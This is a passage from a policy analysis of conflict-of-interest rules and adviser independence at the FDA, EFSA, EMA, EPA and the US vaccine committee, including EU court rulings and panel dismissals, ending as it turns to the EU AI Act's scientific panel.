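In April 2025 the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, announced limits on company employees serving as advisory committee members. The FDA said that the scientific evaluation of new products should be independent, and Makary said that many Americans were concerned about a "cozy relationship" with industry. The policy probably changes little. Industry representatives already had no vote, and a 1997 law requires a seat for them on each panel, according to pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees*.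 In BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'*, Kanter read the law as covering only committees created since then. The policy targets the members whose bias is easiest to recognise and doesn't affect, for example, a professor with a seat on a sponsor's advisory board.

That September George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's head of drug review, said he was considering ending advisory committee meetings on individual drugs. He called them redundant and "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA". He later appeared to back away from the idea, and he left the agency in November. His complaint resembles the one about duplicate reviews at the NRC. It has some force for a drug with clear trial results, but much less for one like aducanumab, where the outside experts disagreed with the agency.

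The investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings in 2025, down from an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Its count is narrower than that of Daval and colleagues. The FDA went against the committee's vote in three of the seven cases, or 43%, compared with 16% between 2020 and 2024. Twice it approved a drug that the committee had opposed, and once it rejected one that the committee had supported. With so few meetings, this is weak evidence of a new attitude. If the true rate were still 16%, three or more disagreements in seven cases would occur about 9% of the time.

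No drug committee met between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. On that day, advisers voted 6–3 against one AstraZeneca cancer drug and 7–1 for a new use of another, according to McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*. In March, an FDA official had complained that too many committee members did not prepare for meetings, according to Sutter's *US FDA Official Lists Adcomm Grievances, Then An ODAC Is Scheduled* (2026).

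In the summer of 2025 the FDA also held two "expert panels", one on antidepressants in pregnancy and one on hormone therapy for menopause. Medical experts and others who follow the agency criticised both as one-sided. FDA officials told the GAO that such panels are not advisory committees and that the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to them. The Act's requirement of fair balance is weak, as American courts have shown, but these panels don't have to meet even that. An agency can pick speakers who share its view and still present the event as outside advice. This threatens independence more than a company employee without a vote does, because the audience may not know how the agency chose the speakers.

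The FDA's leadership has since changed, and on 30 September 2026 the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, began a nationwide search for scientific experts and consumer representatives to fill committee vacancies. The FDA (2026) called the committees a "cornerstone" of its regulatory process, a year after its head of drug review said he didn't think meetings on individual drugs were needed. The new members could supply expertise that some recent meetings lacked, but the FDA will still choose which applications they review.

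## Food and medicines in the EU: stricter exclusion rules and court review

The FDA can grant a waiver to an adviser who owns shares in a drug company. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks from food, animal feed and pesticides for the EU, can't grant one to an expert who owns shares in a company that its work affects. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates new drugs, has more flexible rules than EFSA, and drug companies have challenged those rules in court. In 2024 the EU's highest court held that one expert's conflict of interest can invalidate the procedure behind a binding decision, even if the expert's group is purely advisory.

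### Outside experts who write the analysis

The Fed's council and the Lewis group reviewed work the regulator had already done, whereas EFSA's outside experts write the risk assessments themselves, with support from its staff. The European Commission and the member states then decide whether to allow a product and on what conditions. The experts have no say in that decision, but a conflicted expert can influence the analysis from the first draft, and the Commission usually has no analysis of its own to compare it with. This is a good reason for stricter conflict-of-interest rules than a review panel needs.

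EFSA mostly works on requests from the Commission, but it can take up a subject on its own initiative, which the ESRB's scientists can't. It publishes its opinions, including minority views. Companies that want approval for a product supply many of the studies EFSA reviews. EFSA's Management Board appoints panel members after a public call and can dismiss them for breaking the conflict rules. The Commission must take EFSA's opinion into account, and for some products, such as genetically modified food, it must explain why if it departs from the opinion.

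### The dispute over a cooling-off period

EFSA revised its rules on declarations of interest in 2012 and made explicit for the first time that they also applied to outside contractors and grant recipients, according to FoodNavigator's *EFSA to implement updated rules on conflicts of interest* (2012). The European Parliament wanted EFSA to go further, and could repeat its demands each year when it voted on whether to approve EFSA's accounts. Its resolutions on the accounts have a section on conflicts of interest, as EFSA noted in a paper for its board. In 2014 Parliament voted for a cooling-off period, which EFSA's management opposed, according to GMWatch, a website that campaigns against genetically modified crops.

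In 2016 the campaign group Testbiotech claimed that at least four of EFSA's experts on genetically modified organisms were active in organisations close to the biotech industry, according to GMWatch's *New conflicts of interest at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)* (2016).

EFSA's public consultation on a new policy drew more than 200 comments. Nearly all respondents outside industry wanted EFSA to check experts' ties against everything it works on, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *EU food safety authority execs reject EU Parliament demands* (2017). EFSA's executives refused. They also wanted to leave research funding out of the cooling-off period, but the Management Board intervened to include it. Corporate Europe Observatory welcomed that change and tighter rules on consulting.

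EFSA adopted its new independence policy in June 2017. According to Food Safety News' *More independence for the European Food Safety Authority* (2017), the policy would bar experts who in the previous two years had worked for or advised organisations active in areas "covered by EFSA's remit". EFSA's press release had described the policy the same way, but the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in *New EFSA independence policy likely rejects most Parliament demands* (2017) that the release was apparently wrong about how this cooling-off period would apply. The group expected financial conflicts to remain common on EFSA's panels until at least 2021.

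EFSA's current rules compare most ties only with the work of the expert's own panel, so someone who advises a pesticide company can serve on a panel on food packaging. Critics who compare ties with EFSA's whole remit would count that person as conflicted, so they and EFSA could get very different numbers of conflicted experts from the same declarations.

### What EFSA forbids today

EFSA's board adopted a new independence policy in June 2024, and the detailed rules have applied since 28 March 2025. The table shows how EFSA's *Decision of the Executive Director of the European Food Safety Authority* (2025) treats some ties that panel members commonly have.

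| Tie | While it lasts | After it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Job in the food or feed industry | Barred | Barred for two years, or five as chair |
| Shares in an affected company | Barred | Allowed at once |
| Consulting for a company on the panel's subject | Barred | Barred for two years |
| Consulting for a company on another subject | Allowed, except for agenda items that overlap | Allowed at once |
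| More than 25% private money in relevant research funding | Barred | Barred for two years |
| Patent that is the main subject of the panel's work | Barred | Barred for five years |

It makes sense to treat shares and jobs differently, because selling shares ends the financial stake, while a former employee may keep friends and loyalties at the company for years. Investments that the expert can't influence don't count, so an index fund like those Cecchetti declared at the ESRB wouldn't exclude an expert.

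The bar on industry employees also covers lobbying organisations, and EFSA (2024) lists NGO employees among those it excludes. EFSA tries to keep both kinds of advocate out, whereas the NRC balanced the Lewis group by including critics and defenders of the reactor study.

Experts calculate for themselves whether they exceed the 25% limit on private research money. In one of EFSA's examples, an expert has received €200,000 over two years for research on the panel's subject. The expert can't join if €60,000 of it came from private sources (30%), but has no conflict if €40,000 did (20%). Because the limit applies to the private share of funding rather than the amount, an expert could receive €250,000 from industry if her relevant funding came to €1 million, but not €3,000 out of €10,000. Money that her employer receives also counts if it benefits her research, so a large public grant to her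 institute can bring her below the limit even if her industry funding stays the same.

EFSA also restricts one kind of intellectual conflict by barring experts from assessing their own work. An expert whose paper is one of many under review can sit on the panel but must leave when the panel discusses it. If her work is the main subject, she can't join. The rule doesn't cover experts' beliefs, so a scientist who has spent years attacking a rival's method could still review it.

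Under rules like these, Dr Keller would have almost no chance of joining the panel on bank loss models. EFSA treats consulting as employment if it brings in more than a quarter of a person's annual earnings. If her university pays her €100,000, the bank's €50,000 is a third of her income, so she would count as an industry employee. A smaller fee wouldn't help much, because she advises the bank on the subject the panel reviews. She would have to give up the client and wait two years. Even then, the panel might exclude her because the regulator's model relies on her method.

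EFSA checks declarations more thoroughly than the ESRB appears to. One official assesses each expert's declaration and the legal unit validates the result. Twice a year EFSA checks a random sample and may ask experts for their tax declarations. It can reprimand or suspend an expert who hides a conflict, or dismiss the expert and impose a ban of up to ten years. After a suspension or dismissal, EFSA must also review the scientific work the expert contributed to and establish how much the expert influenced it.

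### Hearing experts, waivers and an exception for pesticides

Rules this strict exclude many people who know how companies make and test their products. EFSA can still invite them as hearing experts, who may give a presentation and answer questions but may not draft the opinion, join the discussion or vote. EFSA publishes their declarations but does not screen them, because it assumes that the limited role is enough protection. In that role, Keller could explain to a panel how banks compile their loss data, but she would then leave, and the panel would not hear her objections to what the others said next.

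EFSA can grant waivers only for working groups, which prepare drafts for the panels, and for peer review meetings on pesticides. The expert's knowledge must be essential, a search must have failed to find anyone else suitable, and inviting the expert only to a hearing must not be enough. People who currently work in the industry or hold shares in an affected company can't get a waiver. EFSA records each waiver in the minutes and in the scientific opinion. The weakness is that an expert with a waiver may help write the draft, which may well give her more influence than a panel member who first sees the text when it is nearly finished.

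The peer review meetings also have a broader exception for participants who now work for a public institution. The two-year wait does not apply to most of their former jobs and clients. They are only barred from assessing applications by companies they worked for or advised in the past two years. A toxicologist who left a pesticide company last month for a national agency could help assess a competitor's product. National authorities send some of the participants, and EFSA probably didn't want to turn away their staff. The exception suggests that a uniform cooling-off period would have deprived EFSA of expertise it needed, although it doesn't show how much.

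### Pharma Mar and the university hospital

The EMA's advisers are further from the final decision than EFSA's. Its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) writes the agency's opinion on a drug, and the European Commission takes the decision. If the Commission departs from the opinion, it must explain the differences in detail, which is a stronger duty to reply than the FDA has. The CHMP can consult a scientific advisory group of outside specialists, who answer the committee's questions but take no part in its deliberations. The group's discussions are confidential, but the EMA's published report on the drug includes the substance of the group's advice.

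The Spanish company Pharma Mar applied in 2016 to sell Aplidin, a drug for a rare bone marrow cancer. The CHMP found that the company had not sufficiently shown that the drug was effective and safe. Pharma Mar asked for a re-examination and for advice from the group on cancer drugs, which met in March 2018. The CHMP stood by its opinion, and the Commission refused the application that July.

Two of the 11 experts in the group worked for a university hospital that housed a cell therapy centre, which manufactured a rival drug, CellProtect, and ran its early trials. One of them chaired the meeting. The other had declared that he was a consultant on CellProtect and an investigator for two other rivals. Pharma Mar argued that the EMA should have excluded both experts, but didn't accuse either of hiding anything.

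Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to have EU institutions handle their affairs impartially. The courts distinguish two parts of this right. Subjective impartiality means that nobody involved shows actual bias. Pharma Mar relied only on objective impartiality, which means that the institution offers enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias.

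The Commission replied that the advisory group only gave advice and that the EMA had consulted it at the company's request. The General Court of the European Union, in *Pharma Mar v Commission* (2020), rejected this defence and annulled the refusal. When several EU bodies contribute to a decision, each must be impartial in its own part, and a failure by one can make another's decision unlawful. Although the group's opinion was not binding, the committee had taken it into account and reproduced it in full in its report, so it could have influenced the result.

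Germany and Estonia appealed, although the Commission and the EMA preferred to start a new re-examination. The appeal concerned the hospital, which the General Court had treated as a pharmaceutical company because it controlled the cell therapy centre. The EMA's policy barred employees of pharmaceutical companies. Estonia pointed out that four of the 4,656 employees at its only university hospital made medicines. At the Charité in Berlin, Germany's largest university hospital, at most 100 of the 20,900 employees did.

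The Court of Justice of the European Union, in its *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023*, agreed with the two governments that only people who work for or with the hospital's commercial unit are barred. The Court noted that university staff were the most important part of the EMA's network of experts and that excluding them could create a shortage of experts, especially for rare diseases. It set aside the 2020 judgment and sent the case back without deciding whether the second expert's work on rival drugs was a problem.

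### D&A Pharma and the rival drug

The Court dealt with that question nine months later. The French company D&A Pharma wanted to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. The CHMP issued a negative opinion in October 2019 because of weaknesses in the design and analysis of the studies. The company requested a re-examination and asked the committee to consult the standing advisory group on psychiatry. The committee set up a temporary group instead. After the company complained of irregularities, the committee dissolved that group before it had given an opinion and set up a second temporary group. After another negative opinion, the Commission refused the application in July 2020.

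One member of the second group, whom the judges called Expert B, was the principal investigator in a large European trial of AD 04, another drug for alcohol dependence. Expert A advised two other drug companies on individual products. The EMA's policy permitted both to take part. As the agency read it, the policy barred investigators from the final deliberations and the vote only when the group was assessing the drug they were testing. The policy's special restrictions for rival drugs covered only people in leading roles, such as chairs.

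The General Court dismissed the company's case in 2022. It held that the drugs were not rivals, since AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus for people who wanted to stop. It also saw no sign that either expert had swayed the group, which had adopted its opinion jointly.

In *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed on each point. A patient may move from one goal to the other during treatment, and a doctor may switch drugs accordingly, so the General Court should have examined more carefully whether the two products could compete. A company also doesn't have to prove that an expert showed bias or influenced colleagues, which it could hardly do when the discussions are confidential. Any member of such a group, not only the chair, can have considerable influence, and a joint opinion does not remove doubt about an expert's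 impartiality.

The Court accepted that the EMA needs good specialists and has wide discretion in writing its conflict rules, but held that the agency may not weaken those rules too far "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available". A company developing a rival drug is likely to benefit if the first drug is refused, so neither an investigator in that company's trial nor a consultant on a rival product can help assess the first drug. The American voting studies found that advisers with ties to a competitor were, if anything, slightly friendlier to a new drug, but the Court's test doesn't depend on how such experts behave on average.

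However, the Court annulled the Commission's refusal for a different reason. The EMA had promised in its guidelines to consult the standing group for the relevant field whenever an applicant properly asked for it. Alcohol dependence belongs to psychiatry, so the committee should have consulted the psychiatry group. The Court did not examine the company's remaining arguments, and it never ruled definitively that AD 04 and Hopveus were rivals. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless states without qualification that a member of the group had a conflict of interest.

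### How far the rulings reach

The part of the judgment about conflicts had its clearest effect in the other case, which concerned Aplidin. On 28 June 2024 the European Commission revoked its refusal of the drug, citing the D&A Pharma ruling, and sent the application back to the EMA. The General Court then closed the case and ordered the Commission to pay the costs, according to European Biotechnology. The Commission thus withdrew its decision because of an advisory group that had met more than six years earlier, in March 2018, and had no vote on the drug.

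Neither company had won approval for its drug, because the judges ruled on the procedure, not the evidence. Pharma Mar withdrew its application in July 2025 during a re-examination, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Withdrawal of application for the marketing authorisation of Aplidin (plitidepsin)* (2025). The Commission also sent the opinion on Hopveus back to the agency. In June 2025 the agency began a separate review of medicines with the same active substance for alcohol dependence, after French officials raised concerns about their effectiveness, according to Indian Pharma Post's *EMA starts review of sodium oxybate in alcohol dependence* (2025).

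Court review protects companies better than consumers. In both cases, a company challenged an unfavourable decision because the experts might have been biased against it. A company that wins approval with the help of a friendly adviser has no reason to sue, and consumer groups find it much harder to bring a case before the EU courts. Yet EFSA's critics worry most about advisers sympathetic to industry. Lawsuits are therefore a poor substitute for rules like EFSA's, which apply whichever side an expert is likely to favour.

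The rulings also matter less for advice on systemic risk that leads to no binding measure, because a bank can't ask a court to annul an ESRB recommendation that has no legal force. But every EU institution must respect the right to impartial treatment, so the reasoning could extend to experts who advise on binding measures against a particular firm, including those on the AI Act's scientific panel.

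The stricter standard delays the EMA's work and leaves it with fewer experts to choose from. Conflict-of-interest concerns about an advisory group held up the review of the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi, according to Pink Sheet's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations*. A hearing for its maker, Eisai, planned for 19 March did not go ahead. The Court had ruled on 14 March 2024, so the agency was probably reacting to the judgment. According to a legal commentary on Lexis+, the standard is likely to cause the most trouble with rare diseases, where qualified experts are few and most of them advise drug companies or run their trials.

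The agency can still consult these people. Its 2016 policy allowed even someone with a current financial interest in the industry to appear as an expert witness, a role similar to that of EFSA's hearing experts. An investigator like Expert B could explain what it is like to run a trial with patients who are trying to drink less, and leave the assessment of Hopveus to others.

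## Environment and vaccines in the US: conflict rules as grounds for replacing advisers

At EFSA, public research money can help an expert qualify for a panel, because it lowers the private share of her funding. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), by contrast, barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees, but still allowed people who worked for the companies it regulates. Since then, two administrations have each dismissed all members of the EPA's main science panels. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the government's vaccine panel and cited their ties to industry.

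### Two panels that matter in court

The Science Advisory Board, which Congress created in 1978, advises on the science behind the EPA's major policies. The EPA must show the board its proposed rules and the research behind them, so the board can take up a subject without being asked.

The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee has seven members and a narrower task. It reviews the basis for national limits on pollutants such as ozone and soot, which the EPA must reconsider every five years. EPA staff summarise the research and assess how well different limits would protect health. The committee discusses their drafts in public and advises the EPA's head, the administrator, in published letters. The Clean Air Act requires the administrator to explain any proposal that departs from this advice, an explanation that few American panels are owed.

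Judges also pay attention to the committee. In Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), a lawyer recalled describing the committee's agreement as "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for an air-quality rule to survive in court. That is probably an exaggeration, but it helps explain why administrations care so much about the committee's seven part-time advisers.

The administrator appoints the members of both panels and can dismiss them at any time. Judge Cote wrote in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020) that EPA officials used to check each member's activities for conflicts. A member with an EPA grant could serve but had to withdraw from discussions of the research the grant funded, and the public minutes recorded the withdrawal.

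Federal conflict rules cover a "particular matter", which excludes broad policy that affects a large and diverse group of people. A national soot limit is probably broad policy of this kind, so a steelmaker's employee may be able to help review it without a waiver, even though a stricter limit could cost her employer a lot of money.

### Is a public grant a conflict of interest?

On 31 October 2017, Scott Pruitt, then the EPA's administrator, issued a directive barring anyone who currently received an EPA grant, or benefited substantially from one, from the agency's advisory committees. It exempted state, tribal and local agencies that received grants. The EPA then began removing serving members. In March 2018 it told Peter Adams, a chemical engineer on its panel for particulate matter, to give up either his grant or his seat. He kept the grant, and the EPA ended his service.

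The directive can reasonably be defended on the grounds that these panels review the EPA's own science, and a scientist who hopes for another grant may hesitate to criticize the agency that awards it. EPA's *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017) presented the policy as a way to protect members' objectivity from real, apparent or potential interference. The agency calculated that members of three major panels had received about $77 million in EPA grants over three years while serving, according to The Daily Signal's *EPA Chief Scott Pruitt Bars Government-Funded Science Advisers From Panels*. The ESRB bars central bank employees from its scientific committee, presumably because of a similar concern about advisers who depend on the people they advise.

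Opponents replied that the EPA awards research grants through competitions with outside reviewers and doesn't control the results. The White House budget office had advised agencies that such a grant should generally not call a scientist's independence on other projects into question, and the EPA's own handbook repeated the advice. Several former officials argued in court that the rule would keep the EPA from using the best scientists. Emmett Clinic's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) summarises the reasoning that grant winners are likely to be leaders in their fields because the competition is tough. Higher education associations made the same objection in a letter to Pruitt, *EPA Advisory Boards and Committees* (2017).

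The $77 million was also less like personal income than it sounds, because research grants mostly pay for laboratories, students and staff. But a professor's career can depend on grants, so the opponents overstated their case if they meant that a grant creates no dependence.

The directive is much harder to defend given whom it didn't cover. If EPA money compromises a university chemist, it is unclear why it wouldn't also compromise a state official whose agency relies on it. The directive also had no matching ban for people whose employers must pay to comply with EPA rules. Under a similar rule for banking, Dr Keller could have joined the panel on loan losses and kept her banking client, but she would have had to leave if the regulator had given her a grant to study loan losses.

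### Fewer academics, and weaker checks on everyone

The effect on membership was quick. New rosters published that November gave more weight to industry and state governments and less to university researchers, according to *EPA*, a news summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists. The EPA also effectively ended its custom of giving members two consecutive three-year terms. *GAO Report on EPA's Science Advisory Panels*, from Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program, says the number of university researchers on key committees fell sharply during the administration's first 15 months.

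The GAO testified that its review found notable changes in composition, regional affiliation or turnover in only four of 18 EPA committees compared with the start of the previous administration. Some of these changes would have happened without the directive, because the administrator could have chosen different people anyway.

GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) also found that the EPA had skipped steps in its appointment process. Its ethics officials had not signed off on 17 of the 74 financial disclosure forms auditors examined. The EPA called the report's main finding "inaccurate and possibly misleading" and said the changes were within the administrator's discretion, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump's EPA Skipped Ethics Reviews for Several New Advisers, Government Watchdog Finds*. This record is hard to reconcile with the directive's stated purpose, because the agency added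 a strict rule for grant holders while neglecting checks that applied to all of its expert members.

### What the courts objected to in 2020

Two lower courts sided with the EPA because they thought judges had no power to review the directive, but appeals courts reversed both decisions in March and April 2020. In the meantime, Cote had ruled for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had sued in New York.

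The appeals court in Washington gave the fullest explanation of what was wrong with the ban. According to Justia's summary of *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020), the EPA had earlier concluded that grant holders could give unbiased advice on matters unrelated to their grants, and it did not rationally explain why it changed its mind. The court did not find the ban illegal merely because it was stricter than the government's general ethics standards. E&E News' *D.C. Circuit hands down 'resounding win for science'* reported that the agency had also failed to consider how the ban affected its legal duties concerning science. The court also held that courts could check whether the agency had followed the government ethics office's process for adding its own ethics rules.

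The EPA lost because it gave poor reasons, so a similar ban with a better explanation might survive. The ruling also did little for the scientists who had already lost their seats. Cote struck down the ban on 15 April 2020 and called the EPA's failings "serious", but she did not require the agency to reopen the membership of any committee, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA's Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*. By then the directive had been in force for almost two and a half years, most of a three-year term.

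### Two sets of advice on soot

Seven people can't cover all the research on a pollutant, so for decades the EPA had added a larger expert panel for each review. In October 2018 it disbanded the one for particulate matter, on which Adams had served, and left the review to the seven committee members. None of them was an epidemiologist, although the case for a stricter limit relied heavily on epidemiology. In April 2019 the committee asked the EPA to bring back the panel or appoint a similar one. The EPA instead hired consultants, who answered members' questions in writing.

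Twenty former panel members met near Washington in October 2019, a year after their dismissal, at a meeting hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists. They reviewed the same EPA draft as the official committee. They recommended lowering the annual average limit on fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air to between 8 and 10, and the daily limit from 35 to between 25 and 30.

The official committee reported that December. It supported keeping the daily limit but could not agree on the annual one. Some members thought recent studies had cast doubt on the annual limit. Others, including the chair, Louis Anthony Cox, were not persuaded that the links these studies found between particles and deaths were causal. The EPA kept both limits in 2020.

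The dismissed scientists had a grievance, and their host campaigns for stricter rules, so their agreement does not prove that they were right. But the EPA's own staff had also concluded in the draft that the evidence could call the annual limit into question. After a change of administration, a new committee with a new expert panel agreed in 2022 that the limit was too lax. Most of its members favoured 8 to 10 micrograms, and the EPA chose 9 in 2024. The evidence had grown in the meantime, but probably not enough to explain why the two committees differed, and the change in membership seems to have mattered more.

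### The resets of 2021 and 2025

Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed both science panels in 2021 and called it a "reset". He cited the grant ban and the loss of the expert panels under his predecessors. Cox lost his seat about six months into a three-year term that EPA (2020) had announced the previous September. Two members of the old clean-air committee returned, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*.

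Dismissed advisers sued Regan, arguing that the new panels were not fairly balanced, and lost. *ACIP Goes Back to Court* (Glasspool Malone and Malone, 2026) cites the case as a precedent for replacing a whole committee. Robert Malone has a stake in the argument because Kennedy appointed him to the vaccine panel, but the precedent is fair to raise.

The next reset came on 28 January 2025, when members of both panels learned by email that they had lost their seats (Michigan Public, 2025). The EPA said the panels had been politicised under Biden and that it wanted to reverse this. It took more than 13 months to fill the clean-air committee and almost 15 to fill the Science Advisory Board, and neither panel could review anything until it was filled.

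Cox again chairs the new clean-air committee. The other members' employers include the steelmaker Nucor, the chemical company Orion Engineered Carbons, and state agencies in Texas and Indiana, according to EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026). *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that none of the seven members is an academic researcher, although such researchers usually make up most of the committee.

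The law requires one member of the committee to be a physician. Joselow (2026) reported in the New York Times that specialists such as lung and heart doctors who had studied air pollution held that seat for about 50 years. The EPA has now given it to an ophthalmologist. The appointment satisfies the wording of the law but gives the committee little help in judging studies of asthma.

The Science Advisory Board, by contrast, has 37 members, of whom 21 come from universities and five from industry, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026). The industry members matter most when the work concerns their employers' products. One employee each from the chemical companies Chemours and Dow also joined the subcommittee on chemical assessments, according to EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Science Advisory Board*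 (2026).

Supporters see the 2026 appointments as a correction. The National Association of Scholars' *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* praises Cox and another returning adviser, Stanley Young, and calls Young's 2021 dismissal a move of "dubious legality". The association discloses ties to both men.

### The vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. The CDC can reject its advice, but insurers and some states base coverage decisions on the process. Kennedy called the members he dismissed a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*).

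The charge would have been much more accurate 25 years earlier. In a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2025, Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found that the share of vaccine advisers who reported a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, or about one person on a committee of 17. Research funding was the most common tie, while fees and shares had become very rare.

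Kennedy had also claimed that 97% of the advisers had conflicts. That number comes from a 2009 inspector general's report on all of the CDC's committees, which found that 97% of disclosure forms had at least one omission, and an omission can be as trivial as a missing date. The inspector general also found a serious problem, which was that the CDC had overlooked or failed to resolve potential conflicts for 64% of its advisers in 2007. That would justify better checks, but it is weak evidence about the people who served in 2025.

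Two of Kennedy's first replacements had served as expert witnesses for plaintiffs suing the vaccine maker Merck. Such work also creates a financial tie, although it would push a member's advice in the opposite direction from a tie to a vaccine maker.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving and set aside the new committee's votes, including one that had weakened the recommendation to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B. The CDC had also cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations without consulting the committee, and he blocked that cut. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge blocks Kennedy's overhaul of childhood vaccine policies*, he found that only six of the 15 members appeared to have any meaningful experience in vaccines. The committee's charter requires such expertise.

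American appeals courts disagree on whether the law's balance requirement gives judges a usable standard, as Judge Cote noted in the case about EPA grants. The vaccine committee's charter demanded expertise, which gave Judge Murphy a definite standard to apply, and he ruled that the committee was unbalanced. His finding concerned the new members' qualifications, so it didn't settle whether the old members had deserved dismissal, and they did not get their seats back.

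The government appealed only the decision on the appointees. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, the appeals court's chief judge said Murphy had not explained why blocking them was legally justified, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026). At the end of the month, the appeal was still pending and the health department was looking for new members, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (2026) from tdefender, an outlet belonging to a group that wants to join the case.

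The committee has not met since December 2025, so it has not recommended a flu vaccine approved in August 2026. One man paid $40 for the vaccine because his insurer would not cover it without that recommendation, according to International Business Times UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026). A recommendation in December 2026 would require many health plans to cover the vaccine from January 2028, but a delay of one month could push that to January 2029.

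### How a conflict rule can choose the advice

Suppose an agency has 40 qualified candidates for a panel on soot, and 24 of them (60%) want a stricter limit. Of these 24, 15 hold grants from the agency and one has industry ties. Of the other 16, two hold grants and ten have industry ties. If the agency bars grant holders, 9 of the remaining 23 candidates (39%) want a stricter limit. If it bars people with industry ties instead, 23 of the remaining 29 (79%) want one.

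An official could apply either rule honestly without knowing what any candidate thinks about soot, but the person who writes the rule can easily guess which way it will tilt the panel. The same is true of strict rules against industry ties, such as EFSA's. People who favour such a rule can still defend it by showing that the tie it targets biases advice. The studies of FDA votes provide some evidence of that for seats on a company's advisory board, but Pruitt offered no comparable evidence about grants.

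Agencies have just as much discretion in enforcing the rules. An agency can examine one candidate's form closely and leave another's unsigned. It can also disqualify a candidate for taking fees from a vaccine maker but not for taking fees from the lawyers who sue that company.

American officials don't need a conflict rule to remove advisers who serve at their pleasure, and both resets at the EPA went ahead without one. Citing a conflict gives officials a respectable reason for removing them and forces the advisers to defend their honesty.

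### Protections against removal

Fixed terms did not protect Cox in 2021 or the advisers whose appointments EPA (2024) had announced four months before the January 2025 email. A term limits how long a member can stay, but it does not guarantee that the member will serve all of it if the agency can end it early. The clean-air committee's new terms also last only two years, so members who want to continue will soon need the administrator's approval.

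If advisers could be removed only for cause, a minister couldn't dismiss them at will before their terms end. The ESRB's scientists have this protection, but a conflict of interest is one of the permitted causes, and the ESRB's rules don't specify how large a tie must be to count as one. A minister in Kennedy's position could use such a clause to dismiss anyone who had ever accepted a research grant from a drug company. The protection works only if the rules define a conflict in advance and someone other than the minister decides whether a member has one.

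It would also have protected Kennedy's own appointees from his successor. Staggered terms would reduce this problem. In March 2026 the administrator filled all seven seats on the clean-air committee on one day. If members served seven-year terms and one seat came up each year, a new administration would not appoint a majority until its fourth year.

Requiring outside bodies to nominate candidates limits whom an official can appoint. For the EPA's panel on pesticides, the administrator must pick seven members from 12 nominees, six from the National Institutes of Health and six from the National Science Foundation. The administrator can still choose the seven most agreeable nominees, but can't appoint anyone whom neither agency nominated. However, both agencies are federal and under the same president, and the health secretary oversees the National Institutes of Health. Scientific academies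 or universities would be safer nominators.

An independent ethics officer could have made the biggest difference to the vaccine advisers. If Kennedy had needed a written finding against each member, he could have removed about one of the 17, judging by the published figures. The EPA's ethics officials work for the agency whose administrator picks the members, which may be why so many forms went unsigned. The Office of Government Ethics is more independent of the agency, but President Trump dismissed its director in February 2025, so the officer would also need protection against dismissal.

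None of these measures forces an agency to use its advisers. An agency can narrow their agenda, as the 2025 executive order did for the reactor committee, or leave seats empty. *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits* (Borst, 2026) reports that the EPA's committee on children's health has been inactive since all its members' terms expired in February 2026. Two advocacy groups are now bringing together former members of that committee and of the clean-air committee to continue their work, much as the soot panel did in 2019. The EPA has no duty to respond to their advice, even though it may be as good as before.

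## AI: the EU AI Act's scientific panel

The EU's newest panel advises on general-purpose AI models. Formally, its members are better protected than those in the US, where officials have dismissed whole advisory panels without showing that any member had a conflict of interest. Members can also warn the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, about a particular model by issuing a qualified alert, which the Office must either act on or close. But the Office helps run the panel's secretariat and decides which company documents members may see, and the Commission decides which members stay after two years.

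Under Article 68 of the AI Act, reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, the panel is supposed to warn the AI Office about systemic risks, help it develop tests of what models can do, and advise it on which models pose a systemic risk. The panel can also help national authorities, although their requests go through the AI Office. The listed tasks don't include a review of the AI Office's own risk analysis like the Lewis group's review of the reactor study. The list isn't exhaustive, so members could probably conduct such a review. But if the AI Office adopts tests they helped design, they would be reviewing their own work.

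### Sixty members and their secretariat

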